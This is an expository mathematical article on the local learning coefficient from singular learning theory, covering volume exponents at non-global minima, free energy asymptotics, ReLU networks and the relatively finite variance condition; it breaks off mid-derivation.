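# The local learning coefficient at local minima that are not global

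## Population loss, local minima and the learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient describes a minimum of a neural network's loss. It measures how fast the surrounding region of parameters with nearly the same loss shrinks as the allowed difference in loss decreases. The smaller the coefficient, the more settings of the weights near the minimum do about equally well. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *The Local Learning Coefficient* as a complexity measure for deep networks. They adapted it from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed from the late 1990s onward for models with redundant parameters.

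In that theory the coefficient also governs the free energy, a score that Bayesian statisticians use to judge a model against its data. Watanabe's formula for the free energy concerns the global minima of the loss. In practice, a network may settle at a local minimum that is not global, where the meaning of the coefficient is less obvious.

### The model, the truth and two losses

A statistical model is a family of probability densities p(x|w), one for each parameter w in a set W of d-dimensional vectors. The data are n independent draws, X₁ to Xₙ, from an unknown density q(x), called the truth. For a neural network, w is the list of all the weights and x is one example, input and label together.

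Take a very small regression network. Its input is a number s, its output is a number t, and it has one hidden unit whose response is a bump of fixed width:

f(s, w) = a · exp(−(s − b)²/2), with w = (a, b).

The weight a sets the height of the bump and b sets its position. Adding noise makes this a statistical model. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, does this for regression networks in general by taking the output t to be Gaussian around f(s, w) and leaving the distribution of the inputs unmodelled. If the noise has variance one, −log p(x|w) is half the squared error, ½(t − f(s, w))², plus a term that does not depend on w.

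The population loss is the expected negative log likelihood under the truth,

L(w) = −∫ q(x) log p(x|w) dx,

and the training loss is the average over the sample,

L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(X_i|w).

For the bump network, the population loss and the training loss are both mean squared errors, up to a factor and a constant. Lau and colleagues point out that the same definitions cover cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The population loss is a fixed function on W, but we can't compute it. We can compute the training loss, which is a noisy estimate of the population loss that changes with every new sample.

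Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, writes the population loss as L(w) = S + D(q‖p_w), where S is the entropy of the truth and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions. D is never negative and is zero only when the distributions agree, so L cannot fall below S. The truth is realizable if L equals S at some parameter, where the model reproduces the truth exactly, and unrealizable otherwise. For the bump network, a true curve with a single bump of the right width is realizable, but a curve with two bumps is not.

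A global minimum w₀ has the lowest population loss in all of W, while a local minimum only has the lowest population loss in some ball around it. The two-bump truth shows that a local minimum need not be global. Suppose the true curve has a bump of height 2 at s = 0 and another of height 1 at s = 10, with inputs spread evenly over a long interval around both. The network can produce only one bump, with height a and center b. It reaches the global minimum by fitting the tall bump (a ≈ 2, b ≈ 0) and leaving the short one unfitted. Fitting the short bump instead (a ≈ 1, b ≈ 10) gives a non-global local minimum. The squared distance from the true curve is about four times as large there, but no small change of the weights reduces it, because a bump that moves away from s = 10 stops fitting the short bump long before it reaches the tall one.

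Bayesian statistics adds a prior φ(w), a density over parameters chosen before seeing the data. The posterior is the prior reweighted by the likelihood of the whole sample. That likelihood is exp(−n L_n(w)), so the posterior is proportional to φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)). Increasing the training loss L_n(w) by δ multiplies the likelihood by exp(−nδ).

### Regular models, and why networks are singular

Watanabe calls a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix measures how strongly the distribution responds to small changes in w. At a parameter that reproduces the truth, it equals the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of L. Models that are not regular are called singular, and they include normal mixtures, hidden Markov models and neural networks. Watanabe explains that a model built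 to extract hidden structure from data naturally becomes singular.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) traces the singularity of networks to symmetries, redundant parameters and invariance under rescaling. The bump network is already singular because when a = 0, the bump's position b has no effect, so a whole line of parameters gives the zero function. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes the same redundancy in larger networks: if all the weights leading out of a hidden unit are zero, the weights leading into it have no effect on the function. The singularity comes from redundancies like these, which let a parameter vary continuously without changing the function. Swapping two hidden units also leaves the function unchanged, but in general it only produces a separate copy of the same minimum, with the same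 shape.

To see the trouble, start with the regular case. Near its minimum the loss is a quadratic bowl,

L(w) − L(w₀) ≈ ½ (w − w₀)ᵀ H (w − w₀),

where H is the Hessian. The parameters within ε of the minimum then fill an ellipsoid whose half-axes are proportional to √ε. There are d of them, so the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), and each parameter contributes one half to the exponent. The same bowl makes the posterior integral easy. The integrand becomes a Gaussian and the integral contributes a factor (2π/n)^(d/2) · det(H)^(−1/2), which is the Laplace approximation. Minus the logarithm of that factor is (d/2) log n plus a constant. Schwarz's Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between models, is this penalty added to n times the lowest training loss.

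Now suppose the true curve is flat at zero, so that the data are pure noise. Every parameter with a = 0 is optimal, whatever b is. The loss gap grows like a² and hardly depends on b, so H has a zero eigenvalue along the line and the Laplace factor divides by zero. For this reason, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) reject both the Laplace approximation and division by the Hessian determinant for neural networks in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*. The parameters within ε of the minimum form a strip around the line, with a width proportional to √ε and a length that does not shrink with ε. The strip's area is therefore proportional to ε^(1/2), rather than the ε¹ that the exponent d/2 would give.

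In this example, the count can be corrected by dropping the flat directions and counting one half for each remaining direction. This works because the optimal set is a smooth line and the loss rises quadratically on either side of it. Lau and colleagues grant that the quadratic method still works under such benign degeneracy. It does not work in general, because optimal sets can cross themselves and a loss can rise more slowly than any quadratic.

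### The learning coefficient as a volume exponent

The general answer comes from measuring the volume itself. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of the parameters whose population loss lies within ε of the global minimum,

V(ε) = ∫ φ(w) dw over all w with L(w) − L(w₀) ≤ ε.

If L is analytic and the prior is smooth and positive, then as ε goes to zero

V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c > 0. The exponent λ is the global learning coefficient, and the integer m, which lies between 1 and d, is its multiplicity. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, derives this law from Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities, which supplies new coordinates in which the loss gap is a single product of powers. Algebraic geometers know λ as the real log canonical threshold. It is always a positive rational number. In a regular model it equals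 d/2, and where the Hessian is degenerate at an optimal parameter with positive prior density it is smaller.

Two losses in two variables show how much the exponents can differ. Both have their minimum value of zero at the origin. For simplicity, we measure plain area inside the square where w₁ and w₂ run from −1 to 1.

For the loss w₁² + w₂², the parameters with loss at most ε form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so m = 1 and λ = 1, which is the regular value d/2.

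For w₁²w₂⁴, the condition is |w₁| ≤ √ε / w₂². When |w₂| is below ε^(1/4), the right-hand side exceeds 1, so w₁ is unrestricted. This part of the square has area 4ε^(1/4). Integrating √ε / w₂² over the rest of the square adds 4ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The total is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2), and the first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. When ε = 0.0001, the disc has an area of about 0.0003 and the second region about 0.76, out of a square of area 4.

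A quicker way to get both numbers is to combine the exponents of one-variable losses. The loss w^(2k) has exponent 1/(2k), because it is below ε only when |w| is below ε^(1/(2k)). Watanabe lists two rules for combining losses that share no variables. Exponents add when the losses add, and the product of two losses has the smaller of their exponents. So w₁² + w₂² has exponent ½ + ½ = 1, and w₁²w₂⁴ has exponent ¼, the smaller of ½ and ¼. The logarithm appears when the factors of a product have equal exponents. In Levine's example w₁²w₂², both factors have exponent ½ and the area is of order ε^(1/2) log(1/ε), which gives λ = ½ and m = 2.

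The variables in actual networks rarely separate so neatly. Watanabe works out a network with three parameters and loss gap (w₁w₂ + w₃)² + w₁²w₂⁴, where separating the variables requires an explicit change of coordinates. This gives λ = 3/4, half the regular value of 3/2.

The coefficient depends on the true distribution as well as on the model. The bump network has λ = ½ when the true curve is flat and λ = 1 when it is a single bump of nonzero height, because both weights then matter. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) interprets λ in bits. Describing a region of volume V inside W takes about −log₂ V bits, so when m = 1, halving an already small tolerance takes about λ more bits. A regular model with a hundred parameters needs about fifty more bits for each halving, and a singular one of the same size needs fewer.

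### The free energy formula at a global minimum

The free energy of a model is

F_n = −log ∫ φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)) dw.

The integral is the probability that the model, averaged over its prior, assigns to the observed sample. A low free energy therefore means that model and prior together predicted the data well. Watanabe's theorem gives its growth with n:

F_n = n L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1).

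The first term is the misfit of the best parameter, and it grows in proportion to the amount of data. The second is a penalty for not knowing where the good parameters are, which a rough argument explains. With n samples, a parameter with a loss gap well above 1/n has almost no weight in the integral, and one with a gap below 1/n has nearly full weight. The integral is then about exp(−n L_n(w₀)) times V(1/n), and by the volume law V(1/n) is about c n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). The negative logarithm of this product gives the formula. The third term is a small reduction due to the extra volume from the logarithmic factor in V. The last term is a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows and includes the effect of the prior's details.

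With a million samples, log n is 13.8 and log log n is 2.6. The penalty is 13.8 for a model with the loss w₁² + w₂² and about 3.5 for one with w₁²w₂⁴, though both have two parameters. If the truth is realizable, the learning coefficient λ also determines the expected error of the Bayesian forecast, which Levine gives as λ/n to leading order.

The rough argument replaces L_n with L. The hard part of the proof is controlling the difference between them, and this does not always work. It works when the true distribution is realizable or regular. For a true distribution that is both unrealizable and singular, *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory* (Watanabe, 2010) proved that the usual asymptotics hold under an extra condition, and studied a case without that condition in which they change. The condition is now commonly stated as relatively finite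 variance, which bounds the sampling noise by the loss gap.

### Networks that settle elsewhere

Everything so far concerns w₀, but training may not find it. Gradient descent follows the training loss downhill from a random start. If the bump starts near s = 10, gradient descent settles on the short bump and stays there. Levine states explicitly that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but not for gradient descent. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, acknowledge that a trained network may not be at a strict minimum of the population loss.

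Training can also include long stretches of mediocre behaviour. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reach a goal in a grid. The goal was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability, then headed for the top-left region wherever the goal was, and only in the third phase went straight to the goal. They estimated the local learning coefficient throughout training, including in the first two phases, when far better behaviour was available.

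The global coefficient cannot describe such minima. The loss at the short bump exceeds the global minimum by a fixed amount δ, so once ε is smaller than δ, the set whose volume defines λ contains no parameters near that point. The free energy of the whole model doesn't describe this minimum either, because the neighbourhood of the short bump enters the integral with a factor of about exp(−nδ). A coefficient for this minimum must be defined on its own neighbourhood, with the loss at the minimum as the baseline.

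The free energy formula also needs the extra condition, which realizability made automatic at w₀ because the density there was the truth. At the short bump the network's density is not the truth, even if a larger network could match both bumps elsewhere in W. Elliott and colleagues state the formula for a ball around a local minimum "under certain technical conditions", which a realizable truth no longer guarantees at a minimum like this one.

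## The coefficient as a volume exponent at any local minimum

Lau and colleagues adapt the global definition to a minimum like the short bump as follows.

Let w* be a local minimum of the population loss L, and let B be a closed ball centered on w* in which no parameter has a lower loss than w*. Define

V(ε) = the volume of the parameters w in B with L(w) − L(w*) < ε.

If L is analytic near w* and B is small enough, then as ε goes to zero

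V(ε) ~ c ε^λ(w*) (−log ε)^(m(w*)−1)

for some constant c > 0. The exponent λ(w*), a positive rational number, is the local learning coefficient, and the positive integer m(w*) is the local multiplicity.

At the short bump, changing either the height or the position raises the loss quadratically, so λ(w*) = 1. The tall bump also has coefficient 1, although its loss is much lower. The calculation subtracts L(w*), so the coefficient depends only on the shape of the loss around the minimum.

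### A polynomial with two minima

A loss with a single parameter θ shows how the shapes of two minima can differ:

P(θ) = θ⁶/6 − 3θ⁵/5 + θ⁴/2.

The derivative of P is θ³(θ − 1)(θ − 2), so the slope is zero at θ = 0, 1 and 2. The global minimum is at θ = 2, where P = −8/15. P also has a non-global minimum at θ = 0, where P = 0, and a barrier between the two minima at θ = 1, where P = 1/15.

Near θ = 2 the second derivative is 8, so the loss gap is about 4(θ − 2)². This gap is below ε on an interval of length about √ε, which gives a coefficient of 1/2. Near θ = 0 the lowest-order term in the loss gap is θ⁴/2, so the gap is below ε on an interval of length about 2(2ε)^(1/4), which gives a coefficient of 1/4. For ε = 0.0001, the interval is about 0.01 long around θ = 2 and about 0.24 long around θ = 0, the minimum with the higher loss.

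The "ball" around θ = 0 is the interval from −r to r. The exponent is 1/4 for any r up to about 1.31, because P does not fall below zero until that point, on the far side of the barrier. With r = 1.5, the interval would contain parameters with negative loss, which count toward V(ε) however small ε is. V(ε) would then approach about 0.19 instead of zero, and the exponent would be 0.

A statistical model can have P as its population loss, up to a constant, but whether its free energy follows these exponents also depends on the sampling noise.

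### Equivalent ways to find the exponent

We rarely know V(ε) explicitly. A second definition uses the zeta function of the loss gap,

ζ(z) = ∫_B (L(w) − L(w*))^z φ(w) dw,

where φ is the prior. The integral converges when the real part of z is positive, and it extends to the rest of the complex plane except for isolated poles, where it blows up. The largest pole is at −λ(w*), and its order is m(w*).

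This is the same number, as grouping the parameters by their loss gap t shows. The volume with a gap between t and t + dt is V′(t) dt, so the zeta function is the integral of t^z V′(t). If V(t) = c t^λ for t between 0 and 1, this integral equals cλ/(z + λ), which has a pole at z = −λ. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (Lin, 2010) applies the same idea to the integral of exp(−n(L(w) − L(w*))). The result is the free energy formula without sampling noise, and Elliott and colleagues point out that it holds at every local minimum without a variance condition.

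The third form is the one that algebraic geometers use for calculations. Hironaka's theorem provides a set of coordinate charts w = g(u) in which the loss gap and the change in volume are both simple products:

L(g(u)) − L(w*) = u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), |det g′(u)| = b(u) |u₁^h₁ ⋯ u_d^h_d|,

with b(u) positive. In each chart, every coordinate with k_j > 0 gives a candidate (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). The coefficient λ(w*) is the smallest candidate over all charts around w*, and the multiplicity is the largest number of coordinates that attain it in one chart.

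Lau, Murfet and Wei (2023), in *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*, the first version of the paper that introduced the coefficient, study the loss gap

K(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴.

The gap (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴ is zero at the origin and along the line w₁ = 1. Near the origin, substituting w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂ turns the gap into u₁⁸ times (u₁ − 1)²(1 + u₂²)⁴. The second factor is not zero near u₁ = 0, so it doesn't affect the exponent. The Jacobian determinant of the substitution is |u₁| in absolute value, so k₁ = 4, h₁ = 1, and the candidate value is (1 + 1)/8 = 1/4. The chart with w₁ and w₂ exchanged gives the same value, so the coefficient at the origin is 1/4. On the line, the gap rises quadratically in one direction and is flat in the other, so the coefficient is 1/2. Halving the number of directions in which the gap rises would give 2/2 =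 1 at the origin, which is an isolated minimum, and 1/2 on the line, putting the two in the wrong order.

### What the definition needs

A smooth prior that is positive at w* does not affect the exponent. Near w* it lies between two positive constants, so including it in the volume changes c but not λ(w*). A prior that vanishes at w* does change the exponent. For the loss w², weighting the volume by |w| raises the exponent from 1/2 to 1.

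Lau and colleagues use a similar bound to prove that the coefficient does not depend on how we parameterize the model. A smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse multiplies small volumes by a factor between two positive constants, so the exponent stays the same. Their example of a regression function w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), with w between 0 and 1, shows why the inverse must be smooth. If f₂ is the true function, the loss gap grows like w¹⁶ and the coefficient is 1/16. Using u = w⁸ as the parameter would give 1/2, but w is not a smooth function of u at zero, so the proof does not cover this change.

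Lau and colleagues also assume that the optimum lies in the interior of W. On the boundary, the shape of W can affect the exponent. Lin computes the exponent of xy² at the origin and gets 2/3 on the wedge 0 ≤ x ≤ y but 1/2 on the wedge 0 ≤ y ≤ x.

The truth does not have to be realizable, and the loss outside the ball does not affect the coefficient. If we raise the tall bump in the true curve from height 2 to height 20, the minimum at the short bump becomes a much worse fit relative to the global minimum, but its coefficient is still 1. Cullen and colleagues explain that the local coefficient is the global one for a smaller problem, in which B is the whole parameter space, the prior is rescaled to have total probability one on B, and w* is a global minimum.

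Lau and colleagues assume relatively finite variance when they introduce the local zeta function. The exponent doesn't depend on this assumption, since Lin's results on zeta functions and volumes apply to analytic functions in general and involve no data.

### Why the size of the ball stops mattering

On a large ball, the exponent can come from a point other than w*. In the example of Lau, Murfet and Wei, the point w* = (1, 0) lies on the line of minima. The loss gap K is never negative, so w* is a minimizer in every ball around it. A ball of radius 0.5 gives the exponent 1/2. A ball of radius 1.2 also contains the origin, which lowers the exponent to 1/4. For ε = 10⁻⁸, the region around the origin has an area of about 0.03, compared with only about 0.0003 for the strip along the line.

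This is because, as Lin proves, the exponent of a compact set is the smallest of the local exponents at its points. A point where the function is not zero has an infinite exponent, so only parameters in B with exactly the same loss as w* affect the exponent. Shrinking the ball can remove some of these parameters, which either raises the exponent or leaves it unchanged.

As the ball around w* shrinks, the exponent stops changing at some positive radius. In the resolution, finitely many charts cover all the points that map to w*, and together they also cover a small neighbourhood of w*. The powers h_j and k_j in those charts determine the exponent for every smaller ball. The exponent stays the same even if the edge of the ball cuts through a line of minima, because Lin shows that cutting away part of a neighbourhood never lowers the local exponent.

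Lau, Murfet and Wei require that no equally good parameter in the ball B has a smaller coefficient than w*. This can fail for a large ball but always holds for a small enough one. Elliott and colleagues instead define λ(w*) as the limit over balls of shrinking radius, which gives the same number.

### Saddle points and unfinished training

A saddle point has parameters with lower loss arbitrarily close to it. Those parameters satisfy L(w) − L(w*) < ε for every positive ε, so V(ε) approaches a positive constant as ε goes to 0, and the exponent is 0 whatever the shape of the saddle. The exponent is also 0 at a checkpoint where the gradient is not zero, since roughly half of any small ball around it has lower loss.

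Lin's thresholds allow absolute values, but counting the parameters with |L(w) − L(w*)| < ε instead would measure how many have nearly the same loss as w*, rather than how many are nearly optimal. At any point with a nonzero gradient, the coefficient would be 1, because the parameters with nearly equal loss form a thin slab whose thickness is proportional to ε. For the saddle w₁² − w₂² it would also be 1, with multiplicity 2. So although Elliott and colleagues estimate the coefficient throughout training, the definition supports their estimates only where the network is close to a minimum.

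It can be hard to tell whether a point is a local minimum. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) constructs a polynomial network with a saddle where the gradient is zero and no direction has negative curvature. The training loss falls along a curve through that point, but only at fourth order, so a test based on first and second derivatives would not detect the decrease.

The coefficient is defined at a minimum of the population loss, but training finds at best a minimum of the training loss. For smooth losses, the two kinds of minima usually resemble each other when the sample size n is large. *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (2026) proves that this can fail for a loss with corners. In the problem it studies, the chance that the training loss has a sharp spurious minimum stays above 0.136 as n grows, and the minima it constructs approach saddles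 of the population loss. The mechanism resembles the function α|w| − w², where −w² comes from the population loss and α|w| comes from sampling noise. As n grows, α shrinks but remains positive with probability 1/2, and whenever it is positive the function has a local minimum at w = 0. The population loss has no minimum there, so the coefficient is not defined at that point.

### ReLU and other activations with corners

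ReLU, max(0, t), has a corner at t = 0, so it is not analytic. Averaging over a continuous distribution of inputs smooths out many of the corners in the loss, but not all. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) proves that the population loss of a small ReLU network is smooth in the region where training finishes, and notes that it is not smooth everywhere. Smoothness also matters at non-global minima. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) describes local minima of the population loss, including spurious ones, for two-layer ReLU networks that can represent the true function.

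Without analyticity, Hironaka's theorem no longer guarantees a positive rational exponent. The function exp(−1/w²) is smooth but not analytic at zero, and the interval where it is below ε shrinks more slowly than any power of ε. The ReLU network max(0, ws) is a simpler example. If the inputs s lie between 1 and 2 and the true output is s plus noise, the global minimum is at w = 1. The network outputs zero for every negative w, so the loss is constant there and each negative w is a local minimum that is not global. On a small ball around such a w, V(ε) stays constant as ε shrinks, so the exponent is 0.

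Many ReLU minima still have an ordinary coefficient. If two positive multiples of an analytic function bound the loss gap from above and below, the gap has the same exponent as that function. For example, when a ReLU unit with weight vector w is trained to match another with weight vector v on standard Gaussian inputs, the loss gap is, to leading order, ¼|w − v|² minus a term proportional to the cube of the angle between w and v. That term is not analytic at w = v, but near v it is much smaller than the quadratic term, so the coefficient is d/2. When there are finitely many possible inputs, the squared loss of a ReLU network is polynomial on each of finitely many pieces of the ball. Lin's theorem then applies to each piece where the loss is not constant, and the coefficient is the smallest of the resulting exponents.

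For ReLU, then, we have to show that a positive coefficient exists at the particular minimum. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) assumes an analytic activation, such as swish, and cites a separate calculation of the ReLU learning coefficient by Miki Aoyagi.

### Two meanings of "local learning coefficient"

The term has an older, narrower meaning. Watanabe defined a local threshold at each globally optimal parameter, and the global coefficient is the smallest of these thresholds. Recent algebraic papers follow this usage and also assume that the truth is realizable. Kurumadani defines the local learning coefficient only at parameters that reproduce the truth. *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani, 2026) does the same, and calculates the coefficient for a model in which test answers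 depend on question difficulty and respondent ability. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) does the same for polynomial networks.

Graziani's smallest example is the network b·a^r·x^r, with weights a and b and an integer r of at least 2. If the true function is zero, every parameter with a = 0 or b = 0 reproduces it. The local coefficient is 1/2 where only b is zero and 1/(2r) wherever a is zero. The global coefficient is the smaller of the two, 1/(2r). The short bump does not reproduce the true function, so it has no local learning coefficient in this narrower sense.

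Because of this difference, not every result carries over to non-global minima. For example, the global coefficient is never larger than a local one in the narrow sense, but it can be in the sense of Lau and colleagues. In their sense, P has a global coefficient of 1/2 and a coefficient of 1/4 at θ = 0.

Formulas for the coefficient may not carry over either. For regression with noise of variance one, let f_w be the network's function, f* its function at w*, and g the true function. The loss gap is

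L(w) − L(w*) = ½ E(f_w − f*)² + E[(f* − g)(f_w − f*)],

where E averages over the inputs. If w* reproduces the truth, the second term is zero, and the coefficient depends only on how fast the network's function changes as w moves away from w*. Lin and Graziani both rely on this kind of simplification. When f* differs from g, the second term can cancel part of the first.

Suppose a model with one parameter w has outputs (w, w²), and the true outputs are (0, ½). The best parameter is w = 0. The first term of the loss gap is ½(w² + w⁴), which alone would give a coefficient of 1/2. The second term is −½w², so the whole gap is ½w⁴ and the coefficient is 1/4. If the true outputs were (0, 0), the coefficient at w = 0 would be 1/2. A formula derived for realizable truths can therefore give the wrong value at a non-global minimum, even if it correctly describes the network's function near w*.

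## Relatively finite variance: when sampling noise is bounded by the loss gap

The learning coefficient is a property of the population loss L, but the posterior depends on the training loss L_n. We can therefore use the coefficient at a minimum to draw conclusions about the free energy only if the sampling noise near that minimum is small enough.

To measure the noise, compare a parameter w with the minimum w* on a single example x. The log density ratio is

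f(x, w) = log p(x|w*) − log p(x|w).

The letter f now stands for this ratio, not for a network's function. Adding it up over the sample gives

n(L_n(w) − L_n(w*)) = f(X₁, w) + … + f(X_n, w).

Each term has mean L(w) − L(w*), the loss gap. The sum therefore has mean n(L(w) − L(w*)) and standard deviation √(n Var f). The geometry describes the mean, and the standard deviation is the size of the noise.

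Let t be n times the loss gap. Only parameters with t not much larger than 1 should contribute much to the free energy. If the variance of f is at most C times the gap, the standard deviation of the sampling noise is at most √(Ct), while the signal is t. For moderate C, the noise can be about as large as the signal at t = 1, but at t = 100 it is at most 10√C, so the signal exceeds the noise as we move away from the minimum.

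If the variance is instead proportional to the square root of the gap, the noise is of order n^(1/4) where the gap is 1/n. For a million samples, that is about 32, while the signal is 1. Sampling noise would then determine which parameters near the minimum fit the sample best, and the volume exponent would no longer give the free energy.

Watanabe gives a simple example of relatively finite variance. The model is a normal distribution with variance one and unknown mean a, and the true mean is zero. Then f = a²/2 − ax, so the loss gap is a²/2 and the variance of f is a², twice the gap. With 10,000 samples, a = 0.01 gives a signal of 0.5 and noise of 1, while a = 0.1 gives a signal of 50 and noise of 10.

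### The condition, and why it forces a unique optimum

Let E stand for the average over x drawn from the truth q. The log density ratio has relatively finite variance if there is a constant c > 0 such that

E[f(X, w)] ≥ c E[f(X, w)²]

for every w in W and every w* that minimizes L over W. This is the form that Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, use. Since it covers the whole parameter set, w* is a global minimum here.

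The condition uses the second moment of f, not its variance. The two differ by the square of the gap, which is negligible compared with the gap when the gap is small. In his 2012 paper, Watanabe requires the inequality only where the gap is below some ε. If W is compact and the second moment is continuous in w, the inequality then holds on all of W, possibly with a smaller c, because the second moment is bounded and the gap is at least ε at the remaining parameters.

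Nagayasu and Watanabe show in one line that the condition leaves room for only one optimal distribution. Let w₁ be another parameter with the lowest loss. The gap at w₁ is zero, so

0 = E[f(X, w₁)] ≥ c E[f(X, w₁)²].

A square with mean zero is zero almost everywhere, so w₁ and w* give the same density at almost every x that q can produce. This property is called essential uniqueness. The minimizing parameters may still form a line or a more complicated set, as long as every parameter in the set gives the same distribution.

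The bump network loses essential uniqueness if the two true bumps have the same height and the inputs lie symmetrically around them. Fitting either bump then gives the same population loss, but the two fits are different functions. Sampling noise alone makes their training losses, multiplied by n, differ by an amount of order √n.

Lau and colleagues list essential uniqueness and the inequality as two separate requirements, and so does *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark paper on sampling from local posteriors. The inequality already implies uniqueness, but assuming uniqueness first ensures that f does not depend on which optimal parameter we call w*. Yano, Maeda and Yamamoto (2024) state in *Statistical inference for quantum singular models* that a regular or realizable truth implies relatively finite variance, which implies essential uniqueness. Uniqueness alone is not enough for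 relatively finite variance, since Watanabe gives a one-parameter model that has a single optimum but violates the inequality.

Yano and colleagues call the condition the weakest currently available for developing the theory. Lau and colleagues describe the theory's technical assumptions as sufficient but not necessary for many of its results.

In the free energy proof, the inequality does its work after the resolution of singularities, where the gap is u^(2k). It limits the second moment of f to u^(2k)/c, and Watanabe deduces that f must contain the factor u^k. The training loss then takes the form

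n(L_n(w) − L_n(w*)) = n u^(2k) − √n u^k ξ_n(u),

where ξ_n is a random function whose distribution approaches that of a Gaussian process. Where u^k is positive, the right-hand side is t − √t ξ_n(u). Apart from the slight dependence of ξ_n on n, the sample size now enters only through t, so signal and noise keep the same proportions however much data we collect.

### Realizable truths

When w* reproduces the truth, the inequality follows from the fact that densities integrate to one. Since q(x) = p(x|w*),

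E[exp(−f)] = ∫ q(x) p(x|w)/p(x|w*) dx = ∫ p(x|w) dx = 1.

Adding E[exp(−f)] − 1, which is zero, to the mean of f gives

E[f] = E[f + exp(−f) − 1].

The function t + exp(−t) − 1 is zero at t = 0, positive everywhere else, and close to t²/2 for small t. Its ratio to t² decreases as t grows. So if |f| never exceeds M, we have

E[f] ≥ B E[f²], with B = (M + exp(−M) − 1)/M².

For M = 1 the constant B is about 0.37, and it approaches 1/2 as M shrinks. Watanabe uses the same function in his 2010 paper.

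Large values of f need separate treatment, because t + exp(−t) − 1 grows only like t for large positive t, more slowly than any multiple of t². Gaussian noise produces such values, but in regression we can calculate both moments directly. Let Δ(s) be the change in the network's output at input s when the parameter moves from w* to w, and let z be the noise, with variance one. Then f = ½Δ² − zΔ, and

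E[f] = ½E[Δ²], E[f²] = E[Δ²] + ¼E[Δ⁴].

If |Δ| is at most D, the second moment is at most (2 + D²/2) times the mean. For a bump network with heights between −2 and 2, D is at most 4, so c = 1/10 works for every truth the network can represent. Graziani similarly checks Watanabe's hypotheses for polynomial networks with Gaussian noise, using the compactness of the parameter set to bound the largest distance from the truth.

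The inequality can fail when the parameter space is not compact, even if the truth is realizable. In *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning*, van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2015) let the mean a of the normal model range over the whole real line. If the true mean is zero, the second moment of f is (2 + a²/2) times the gap, and this factor grows without bound as a moves away from zero. The failure is harmless because it comes from means so far from the truth that the data easily exclude them, and the sample mean still has an expected excess loss of only 1/(2n). Watanabe's version for small gaps holds in this example.

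The proof breaks at the cancellation when q differs from p(x|w*). The integral becomes

E[exp(−f)] = ∫ (q(x)/p(x|w*)) p(x|w) dx,

which need not equal 1. The mean of f is then

E[f] = E[f + exp(−f) − 1] + (1 − E[exp(−f)]),

and the second part can be negative and cancel most of the first. A non-global minimum always faces this problem, because its density is never the truth.

### Regular truths

If L has a single minimizer w* in the interior of W and the Hessian H there is positive definite, the condition holds even when the model cannot represent the true distribution. With v = w − w*, the loss gap near w* is approximately ½vᵀHv, which is at least ½h|v|², where h is the smallest eigenvalue of H.

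The ratio f is zero at v = 0, and for small v it is approximately −v · ∇log p(x|w*). Its second moment is therefore approximately vᵀGv, where

G = E[∇log p(X|w*) ∇log p(X|w*)ᵀ].

This is at most g|v|², where g is the largest eigenvalue of G. Both sides of the inequality are quadratic in v, so near w* any c below h/(2g) works. Away from w* the gap has a positive minimum, so by compactness a small enough c works there too. The argument also covers a network whose only other minimizers are copies of w* with hidden units swapped, because the copies give the same distribution and have the same Hessian up to a reordering of the weights.

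When w* reproduces the true distribution, G and H are the same matrix and the ratio of gap to second moment tends to 1/2 in every direction. Misspecification changes this ratio but cannot make it tend to zero. Suppose the normal model still assumes variance one, but the data have variance 4. The gap is again a²/2, while the second moment is 4a² + a⁴/4, so the ratio tends to 1/8. At t = 1 the standard deviation of the noise is about 2.8 instead of 1.4, but it still does not grow with n.

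The same calculation works in a small ball around the short bump, where the Hessian is positive definite even though the network misses the tall bump entirely.

### Convex sets of densities

The proof for the realizable case uses E[exp(−f)] = 1, but it also works if E[exp(−f)] ≤ 1, because the extra term 1 − E[exp(−f)] is then zero or positive. Van Erven and colleagues credit Jonathan Li's 1999 doctoral thesis with the result that this inequality holds whenever the model's densities form a convex set, meaning that the model contains every weighted average of any two of its densities.

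To see why, take the best density p* = p(x|w*) and any other density p in the model, and mix them: (1 − s)p* + sp, with s between 0 and 1. The mixture belongs to the model, so its loss cannot be below that of p*. The slope of the loss at s = 0 is therefore not negative. This slope is

−E[(p(X) − p*(X))/p*(X)] = 1 − E[p(X)/p*(X)],

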